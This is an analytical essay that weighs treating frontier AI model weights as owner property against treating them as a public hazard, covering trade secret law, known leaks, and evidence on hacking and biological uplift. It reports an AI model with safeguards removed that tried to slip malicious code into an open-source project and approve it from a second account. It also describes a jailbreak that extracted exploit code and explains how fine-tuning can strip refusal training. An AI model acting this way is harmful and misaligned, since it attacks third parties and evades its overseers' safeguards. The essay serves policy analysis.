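# Model Weights as Hazardous Material Rather than Intellectual Property

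## What model weights are and why they are guarded

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model has billions or trillions of them, and anyone with a copy, the matching software and enough computing power can run the model. Most companies that build frontier models (models about as capable as the best in existence at the time) keep their weights secret. One reason is commercial, since weights are expensive to produce and competitors would like to have them. As models have improved, public safety has become a second reason. Some of what a frontier model can do would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and its developer cannot monitor how a stolen copy is used. Both reasons favour secrecy, but they can call for different amounts of it, and they give different people a say in how weights are guarded.

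### How training produces weights

Today's AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of small processing units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called a bias, and puts the total through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A weight is the strength of the connection between a neuron and one of its inputs. If the weight is near zero, that input has almost no effect on the neuron's output. The term "model weights" usually includes the biases too.

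The weights start out random, and so the first outputs are noise. In the long first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and at each step the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that really came next, computes an error L, and works out how L would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

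new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After training on trillions of tokens, the weights have values that predict text well, which requires a good deal of knowledge about chemistry, computer code and everything else people write about. Nobody sets these values by hand or can tell by looking at one which fact it holds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, states that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

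Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training that starts from existing weights. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, to specialise a model in a task such as reading X-rays, or to teach it to refuse certain requests. It can be very cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model for about $10,000, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Running a finished model is called inference. The computer reads the weights, does the multiplications, produces a token, and repeats. Unlike training, this doesn't change the weights. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone asks a question, but answering one question costs very little compared with training. A copy of the weights is worth stealing mostly because the thief can run the model without paying to train it.

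### Open weights, closed weights and safeguards

A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The weights of a closed-weight model stay on machines the developer controls, and users can access the model only through a service.

Both closed and open models vary in how much access they give. Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all, is at the closed end of the range that Bengio and colleagues set out. Models that people can use only through a particular app come next, followed by models with an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its API without giving them the weights. On the open side, anyone can download Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. A few developers also release their training data and code, and only their models come close to what programmers normally mean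 by "open source", though people often use the phrase for any model they can download. Llama's licence restricts how people may use the model, and Meta does not publish the training code.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A hosting site can take the model down, which will stop casual users, but it cannot delete the copies other people have already downloaded. If somebody finds a flaw, the developer cannot make those people install a fix, whereas a company that runs a closed model can correct it for every user at once.

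The difference matters most for safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because fine-tuning has taught the model to refuse. Others are separate from the weights, namely filters on inputs and outputs and checks on who holds an account. Someone who runs a private copy avoids the filters and account checks, and can remove the refusals with more fine-tuning. The same weights are therefore more dangerous on a stranger's machines than on the developer's.

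### What a thief gains and still needs

The best-known study of how to protect weights comes from RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation. RAND focused on weights rather than training data or source code partly because the weights are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training GPT-4 took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for thousands of years. Both models are now well behind the frontier, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

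Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training the model. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it.

The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how large they are and how they connect. Without it, a stolen weights file is just a very long list of numbers. But keeping the architecture secret offers only weak protection, because an engineer can memorize it and far more employees need to know it than need to read the full weights. The structure of the stolen file may also reveal much of the architecture.

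Computing power is a more serious requirement, though still a modest one next to training. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. At that price, the $78 million that went into GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The estimate is now dated, both because chips have changed and because newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation. Frontier weights also run to terabytes, too much for the memory of a single graphics processor, so a thief needs a set of linked machines. A state or a well-funded criminal group can rent or buy those, but an amateur with a laptop cannot do much with the file.

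*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, calls possession of the weights functionally equivalent to having trained the model. That is about right for someone who only wants to use the model, but it overstates the case for someone who wants to build the next one, because the company that trained it also has the data, the code, the results of failed experiments and the people who remember them.

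In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee expects a thief to learn little about AI research from the weights beyond the architecture, though anyone able to steal them has probably taken research secrets too. Banerjee also expects little profit from offering the stolen model to the public, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs and could undercut the thief. Banerjee doubts that another state would pay $100 million or more for a copy, because if open-weight models are only months behind, the state would be paying for only a few months' lead.

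Two items on Banerjee's list do look valuable. One is misuse without safeguards, for example for surveillance or weapons development, and the other is early access to a model that its developer has not released. Suppose a company has an internal model that makes its own AI research go five times faster. A country that steals it could speed up its own research in the same way and perhaps overtake the company's home country. The value here comes from using the model privately, and a thief who does that has little reason to let anyone know.

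A competitor can also get at a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the other model's outputs (distillation). *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleges that several Chinese companies have done this.

RAND also concentrated on weights because they are easier to guard than other parts of an AI system. A file of several terabytes is slow to copy and hard to move unnoticed. Most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a company can provide those through an interface that prevents users from reading the weights. Training data, by contrast, often comes from public websites. But a commercial model must be online all the time to serve customers, so a company cannot simply store the weights offline.

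### Leaks and thefts so far

In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had been offering LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and a copy was publicly available for download within about a week of the model's announcement. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the other leak and said an employee of a customer with early access had posted a compressed version of an older model. Both leaks happened after the developer had shared the weights with outsiders, and neither involved a break-in at the developer.

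RAND's count is therefore consistent with the statement by Bengio and colleagues that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft. They were writing about the theft of weights, and they noted that intruders had got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email.

A year later the statement needs a qualification. Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. In the first, attackers used stolen internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, they broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and ran their own job there. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks has since confirmed that the attackers reached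 "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, specifically lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. The two reports differ on the timing. Claims Journal ties the exposed models to the first intrusion, while 杨 says the second exposed more customer data.

The attackers do not seem to have been after the weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators traced the first intrusion to a well-known criminal group with financial motives. 杨 says the group wanted access tokens, which let a buyer run models at the victim's expense. Still, the company itself has publicly confirmed that criminals accessed model weights. Nothing in the reports suggests that any of these weights came from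 a frontier model.

On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the anonymous user burner22 claims in *numbat* to have a copy of an unreleased Anthropic model, saved partway through pre-training. The page describes about 14 trillion weights in 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes, but its table lists only the first file. The sizes are consistent, since 14 trillion weights at half a byte each take up 7 terabytes before any overhead, but anyone could have calculated figures that match. The page includes no confirmation from Anthropic or anyone else in a position to know, so the post cannot count as a documented theft.

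As of early December 2026, no frontier developer has publicly confirmed that someone stole the complete weights of one of its frontier models. But a theft could have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a company that did notice would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Banerjee points out that a developer could recognise its own model if the thief offered it to the public, for instance if the developer had trained it to give a known response to a secret passphrase. That test wouldn't help if an intelligence service kept the model to itself, which it would have diplomatic reasons to do.

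### Two reasons for secrecy

RAND gives two reasons for guarding model weights. Companies have always had a commercial motive, and concern that future models may matter for national security adds a second, which RAND describes as "the security and interests of the broader public". The same file can therefore be both a company's most valuable asset and a danger to people outside the company.

Companies normally work out their security plans in private, because publishing the details would help attackers. But RAND argues that once a company's responsibility goes beyond its own finances, a mistaken or eccentric judgement by one security team can hurt many people outside the company, so governments need a way to discuss with the company how good its protection is. RAND built its scale of five security levels to give both sides a shared vocabulary.

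RAND also limits its recommendations to models whose weights are critical to protect. Danger to public safety is only one reason they could be critical, and RAND adds that methods for judging which models are that dangerous are still at an early stage.

These two motives lead to two views of why an owner keeps weights secret. On the property view, the owner does it for its own benefit and so decides how well to guard them. On the hazard view, the owner of dangerous weights keeps them secret for the public's safety and so has duties to others. Suppose a company delays an expensive security upgrade to save money. On the property view, this is a business decision, perhaps a foolish one, and the company bears the loss if thieves get in. On the hazard view, if the weights are dangerous, the company has also put other people's safety at risk, a decision it was not entitled to make alone.

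## Weights as the owner's property

On the property view, frontier weights are like any other product that is expensive to make and cheap to copy. In *CloakLM*, a proposal for scrambling weights in a chip's memory, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) note that for many companies the trained model is the entire product. If competitors could often use stolen copies instead of training their own models, fewer companies would pay for training. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which brought member states' trade secret laws closer together, has the same rationale. Businesses invest in know-how because they expect a return, and theft discourages that investment.

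The view also addresses the worry that owners might be careless. An owner knows its systems better than any regulator does and has a lot to lose if a competitor gets the weights, so it has good reason to choose a sensible level of security, much as a jeweller chooses a safe. This argument is strong as long as the owner bears nearly all of the loss.

### How trade secret law covers weights

Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any financial, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, however it is stored. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out. Article 2 of the European Union directive sets nearly the same test. The information must not be generally known to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must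 have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Closed weights easily meet these conditions. Outsiders don't know the numbers, customers normally can't work out the full set from a model's answers, and competitors would pay for them. Since potential value is enough, an unreleased or half-trained model can also qualify. Openly published weights don't qualify because they are no longer secret.

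Trade secret law gives the owner a narrower right than a patent would. A rival that independently trains an equally good model does not violate it. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists independent discovery among the lawful ways to acquire a secret under the EU directive, along with studying or testing a product that is on the market. Distillation, in which a customer trains a model on the outputs of the owner's model, is therefore harder for the owner to challenge than theft of the weights file, and the outcome may depend on whether the customer broke the terms of service.

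Trade secret law does not require an owner to keep its secret. The owner may share the weights with a cloud provider, sell them, publish them (a later section covers whether danger changes that) or store them badly. A careless owner may lose its legal protection, but it has no duty to anyone else under trade secret law. The preamble to the European Union directive mentions a "duty of care" to preserve confidentiality, but only as a reason to limit how long the holder has to sue.

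In that preamble, public safety is also a reason to limit secrecy. Remedies for the holder should not undermine public safety or health, and a whistleblower may reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing. The hazard view needs almost the opposite rule, one that keeps information secret for public safety even when its owner wants to release it.

### Why copyright is doubtful

Copyright would be useful to an owner after a leak because it does not end when a work becomes public, and it binds everyone who makes a copy, including people who have never dealt with the thief. But it is far from clear that weights qualify for copyright.

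American copyright covers original works by human authors. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court denied copyright to a telephone directory's alphabetical listings because hard work without any creativity is not enough. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a machine cannot be the author. Engineers choose the training data and design the network, but an algorithm sets every weight, and under *Feist* the cost of running it does not make the weights original.

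Copyright covers computer programs, including machine code generated automatically from a programmer's source code. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection, but weights, unlike machine code, are not a translation of anything the engineers wrote. The developer's better argument is probably that the weights reflect its creative choices about data, as an anthology reflects its editor's taste. A court might accept this, but a company would be unwise to depend on it.

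### What counts as reasonable measures

The law firm Winston & Strawn points out that the EU directive contains no list of reasonable steps. American law has no fixed list either, so the standard comes from court decisions.

*Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991) concerned drawings of parts for printing presses. Rockwell kept them in a vault and made employees sign for them, but it also gave thousands of copies to outside machine shops and did not make sure it got them back. A trial judge threw out Rockwell's claim, but the appeals court revived it in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner. He reasoned that an owner who spends almost nothing on protection probably has little worth protecting, but that each extra precaution costs money and gets in the way of work. A jury should therefore weigh the burden of further precautions on the owner against their benefit to the owner.

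Courts do not expect an owner to protect a trade secret against every form of spying. In *E.I. duPont deNemours v. Christopher* (1970), photographers had flown over a half-built chemical plant to discover a secret process. The court held that the company did not have to put a roof over the construction site. In *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018), a boat builder did not do enough to protect its customer information. An executive had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company still encouraged him to keep the information on his own phone and laptop.

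For an AI company, this suggests that access limits, confidentiality agreements and competent network security would normally be enough, even if a foreign intelligence service could get past them. Harm to strangers does not affect how much protection is required. The preamble to the European Union directive likewise treats information as commercially valuable if its misuse would harm the person who lawfully controls it. If two models are worth the same to their owners, both owners must take the same care, even if one model can help to design a pathogen and the other only writes advertisements.

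### What the owner loses and for how long

An owner whose weights are stolen loses sales and some of its lead over competitors, but it keeps its staff, its customers and the cost advantage that Banerjee points to. Jain and colleagues therefore overstate the loss when they write that theft eliminates the competitive advantage entirely.

The loss also shrinks as better models appear. Let π be the monthly profit a company earns only because rivals have nothing as good, s the share of that profit a theft would destroy, and h the number of months in which the advantage halves. If the theft happens t months after launch, adding up the lost profit over all later months gives

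loss = s × π × 2^(−t/h) × h / ln 2

Suppose the advantage is worth $100 million a month at launch and halves every three months, and a theft would destroy half of what remains. A theft on launch day costs the owner about $216 million. Six months later it costs $54 million, and after a year less than $14 million. These inputs are invented, but competitors' progress also reduces the real loss over time. Once anyone can download an equally good open-weight model, the owner has few sales left to lose from theft, though the file may still reveal design choices used in the owner's newer models.

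An owner that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on guarding a model as the model ages.

### What the law can do after a theft

The owner can sue the thief and anyone who takes the secret knowing it was stolen. In the United States, the owner can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop using or disclosing the information. The owner can also claim damages for its losses and for the thief's gains, and a court can award up to twice that amount on top if the theft was wilful and malicious.

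Criminal fines for organisations also depend on the secret's value. The US statute, as published on WIPO's website, sets the maximum fine for theft at $5 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organisation avoided. A company that saved $200 million in training costs by stealing weights could face a fine of $600 million or more.

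In an emergency, a judge can order officers to seize property before the accused person hears of the case. The owner must show, among other things, that an ordinary order would not work and that the person has the secret. Seizure could work well against an engineer who keeps the weights on a hard drive at home, but it is much less useful if the drive is in another country or the engineer has already sent copies to friends.

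In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), the DVD industry's licensing body sued people who had reposted online a program that broke the encryption on DVDs. A California appeals court refused a preliminary injunction, partly because so many people had probably already seen the information that it was no longer secret. The owner of leaked weights could lose for the same reason, but could still pursue the original thief.

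Damages can make up for lost sales, at least in principle. They work best against a solvent competitor within reach of the courts. Even then, as the European Union directive acknowledges, lost profits are hard to prove when the information has no market price. Damages are little help against an anonymous uploader or an intelligence service. They also go to the owner, and other victims need a different legal basis for any claims, which a later section covers.

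### The Linwei Ding case

The best-known American prosecution for AI theft did not involve model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential text into the Notes app on his work laptop in May 2022, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips, the machines that hold them and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. In 2023 he founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Google discovered the early uploads in late December 2023, about 19 months after they began. FBI agents searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

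Prosecutors charged him with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. The two offences differ in what the thief must intend:

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who must benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent, in any way |
| Injury to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will happen | Irrelevant |
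| Maximum for a person, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Google's security was an issue at the trial. The indictment lists guards, cameras, badges, two-factor logins, logs of file transfers, restricted access, confidentiality agreements and staff training. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents and that some carried no confidentiality notice. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, treating Google's measures as reasonable enough even though they had missed the copying for 19 months.

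The jury did not find 97 of the 112 alleged Google secrets proven, according to a defence filing described in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). Weak security could be the reason, but the jury could equally have doubted that the information was secret or valuable.

Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand. In June 2026 he wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had finished the uploads in April, and Chhabria said at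 a hearing that the plans Ding made that autumn to work with Chinese state bodies were poor evidence of his intent in April, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000. As of October 2026, both sides were appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is contesting the theft convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

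The espionage offence protects interests besides the owner's. A thief can commit it without hurting the owner, and it carries the heavier penalty. In a pretrial ruling covered in Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), Chhabria held that the benefit to a foreign government may be strategic, tactical or reputational, and that the government need not have sponsored the theft. Since creating that offence, Congress has gone further by passing a law that, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains, requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or profit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities under this law in October 2026.

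The concession is still narrow, because it concerns rivalry between states. Neither offence would fit well if someone stole weights to make a weapon, with no foreign government involved and no interest in money, though hacking laws might still apply. Both offences also require a trade secret. If Google had not protected its designs well enough for them to count as trade secrets, both sets of charges would have failed, no matter how much a foreign government stood to gain.

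## The argument that weights are a public hazard

Trade secret law protects the owner of weights, and the economic espionage offence also protects the state. Neither gives a hospital's patients any say in how an AI company guards its weights, although hackers with a stolen model might shut the hospital down. The hazard view gives them a say, on the strength of five premises:

1. Some models can substantially help people cause mass harm.
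2. Whoever holds the weights and enough computing power has that capability.
3. The owner's safeguards do not bind a thief.
4. A leak cannot be undone.
5. Most of the harm falls on people other than the owner.

Conclusion: the owner of such weights owes the public secrecy, and may not waive that duty alone.

Mass harm here means many deaths, or damage on the scale of a long failure of the power grid or the banking system. Whether a given model can help cause such harm is the hardest of these points to establish and takes the most evidence.

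### Weights and information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that true information will spread and cause harm, or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough to create the risk. For example, a capable physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the details.

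Weights look most like a data hazard, but they differ from a dangerous fact in at least two ways. A person can learn how to make a poison by reading the recipe, but has to run a model to get anything out of its weights. Weights are also easier to contain, because nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers or read them out over the phone.

In other respects weights are worse than a recipe, which is the same for every reader and can't help someone who gets stuck. A model can answer follow-up questions, find the mistake in a failed attempt and write the software for the next one. The weights may also be dangerous in ways their owner hasn't discovered yet.

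The public also loses less when weights are kept secret than when facts are. People can't use a recipe without knowing it, but a company can sell a model's answers to millions of people without releasing the weights. The public therefore still gets most of the benefit, which makes a duty of secrecy easier to justify.

### Can a model substantially help hackers?

The best evidence of dangerous capability concerns hacking. On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. It also chained several flaws into longer attacks. Anthropic gave the model only to a group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical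 software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic restricted access because it judged that the model's hacking skills far exceeded those of earlier models and that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for general release. When Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use in June, it said it had always hoped to do so once safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

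A company that sells AI benefits when its product looks formidable, so outside checks matter here. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It distinguished finding a flaw from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit building. On these, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

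The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI scanners, which had presumably found most of the flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

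*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a significant improvement on complete, multi-step attacks against simulated networks. Mythos Preview finished one network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, where every other model had failed all ten. However, the networks were vulnerable by design, and Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

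Three months later, AISI removed the normal safeguards from several models, gave them internet access and ran a single challenge 122 times. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change, but it had picked the wrong project. The attempt showed more skill than judgement, and a human attacker could have supplied the judgement it lacked.

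This evidence shows that the model can help substantially with hacking. Mass harm is less certain, because it depends on how many systems attackers could hit before defenders patched them. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip notes opinions ranging from possible damage of hundreds of billions of dollars to the view that the model is overhyped. Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 went on general release without a catastrophe, but that evidence is weakened by the fact that GPT-5.5 was less capable than Mythos at building exploits and its users were subject to OpenAI's safeguards.

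### Can a model substantially help make biological weapons?

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. It meets the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic treats the model as meeting the lower threshold, but admits that it is hard to be sure. It places the model just short of the higher threshold, and says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models.

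That decision draws on several small trials with people. A second test report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, followed in September and included a repeat of one of these trials.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a crop from an engineered disease, Mythos 5 | Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | Three experts on plant disease against three generalists | Two of the generalist teams beat all three expert teams |
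| The same task, Mythos 5.1 | Five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | Two experts against three generalists | Experts slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the groups apart |
| Planning a biological catastrophe, Mythos 5 | Five teams of three | None reported | Teams reported moderate to high help, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Designing a new chemical agent, Mythos 5 | Ten chemists with doctorates | Seven with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate help, and a clear advantage over the internet alone |

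In the crop trial, the most striking one, teams had 16 hours to produce plans that expert graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But every team had the model, so the trial compared experts with generalists, and the time saved is the graders' guess rather than a measured difference between people with and without AI. The chemical trial did include participants who worked without the model, but only three. Anthropic also did not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory, where many plans that look good on paper fail.

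The numbers are larger in automated tests. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.22. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics also asked models to predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences would perform an unnamed function. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, who had done the same task. Both tests measure only parts of the work, and neither involves growing or spreading anything.

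The people most likely to need a model's help may benefit least from it. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 documented scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew enough to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them forward. Reviewers rated the model's help in developing catastrophic scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, one chemist gave it a 0, and no one gave it a 4.

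thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, draws a useful distinction in a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The risk report cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. (Uplift is the extra help that a model gives someone beyond what other sources could provide.) If AI only makes existing experts work 1.42 times as fast, thezvi is not very worried. The greater danger is that it enables people to do things they could not have done at all. The trials show some of this among people with doctorates, and say little about novices.

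Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This falls well short of showing that the models would provide such help. Still, the broadcaster WDBO reported in 2026 that unnamed actors had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) dates the misuse cases it published to the period from December 2025 through August 2026.

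On this evidence, the best models can probably speed up skilled people who want to make a biological weapon, and may give unskilled people a real chance of making one. The hazard view doesn't depend on certainty about either point, because even a modest probability of a pandemic is a good reason for care. But published tests have not proven that the models help novices make biological weapons.

### What hardware does a thief need?

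Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish how many weights their frontier models have, so an estimate must start from an assumption. To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the chips' memory, along with working space for the text it is processing. With N weights of b bytes each and 30% extra for working space,

memory = 1.3 × N × b

One common type of server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, about 1.13 terabytes in all. Developers can also compress the weights to half a byte each at some cost in quality. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the smallest set-ups look like this:

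| Number of weights | Bytes per weight | Memory needed | Servers | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1.3 TB | 2 | $35,000 |
| 5 trillion | 0.5 | 3.25 TB | 3 | $53,000 |
| 5 trillion | 1 | 6.5 TB | 6 | $105,000 |
| 10 trillion | 1 | 13 TB | 12 | $210,000 |

Each row is enough to run one copy of the model, which can handle many conversations at once. A group planning a biological attack would hardly need more, since it would be asking questions over weeks and doing most of its work in a laboratory. Large-scale hacking uses far more computation. In some of its simulated attacks, AISI gave each attempt 100 million tokens. If a rented cluster processes 5,000 tokens a second, one attempt occupies it for about five and a half hours. A criminal who wants to attack thousands of companies at once needs to run many copies of the model, which costs correspondingly more.

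An intelligence service or a successful ransomware gang could afford to rent these servers. A lone extremist probably couldn't run the model this way, because splitting it across several servers takes engineering skill as well as money. A cloud company might also ask what the machines are for. Running the model from ordinary computer memory would be cheaper, but the answers would come slowly.

People who lack the hardware to run a stolen model could still use one. A gang with six servers could sell access over the internet, and its customers would need only a browser. If someone posted the weights publicly, several such services might appear, including some in countries that would not shut them down.

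Not everyone who can run a model can use its full capability. Anthropic found that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes scientific expertise, experience with language models and, often, repeated attempts. Stealing the weights does not provide that expertise or experience, but an intelligence service can hire people who have both, and hacking groups already know how to hack.

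### The same weights under different safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic states that Fable 5 has the "same underlying model weights" as Mythos 5. The company's September report describes their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as "sharing identical model weights".

The two products differ in the software around the model. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, it stops Fable 5 from responding. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. For trusted partners, the company switches off some of the classifiers without changing the weights.

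Someone who copied the weights from a server that runs Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5. An accident at Anthropic shows how separate the classifiers are from the model. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors who rate the models' answers. A single setting had disabled them for roughly 50,000 people, according to rud.is, and the models kept working without them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this lapse the most serious disclosure in the August risk report. Anthropic later reviewed the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

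A developer's refusal training remains in stolen weights, but a thief can remove it by fine-tuning. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models for testing. These lack the training to refuse harmful requests, so a thief who took one would have little left to remove.

One might object that criminals can get around safeguards without stealing the weights, by using jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its classifiers into allowing a forbidden request. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off every user.

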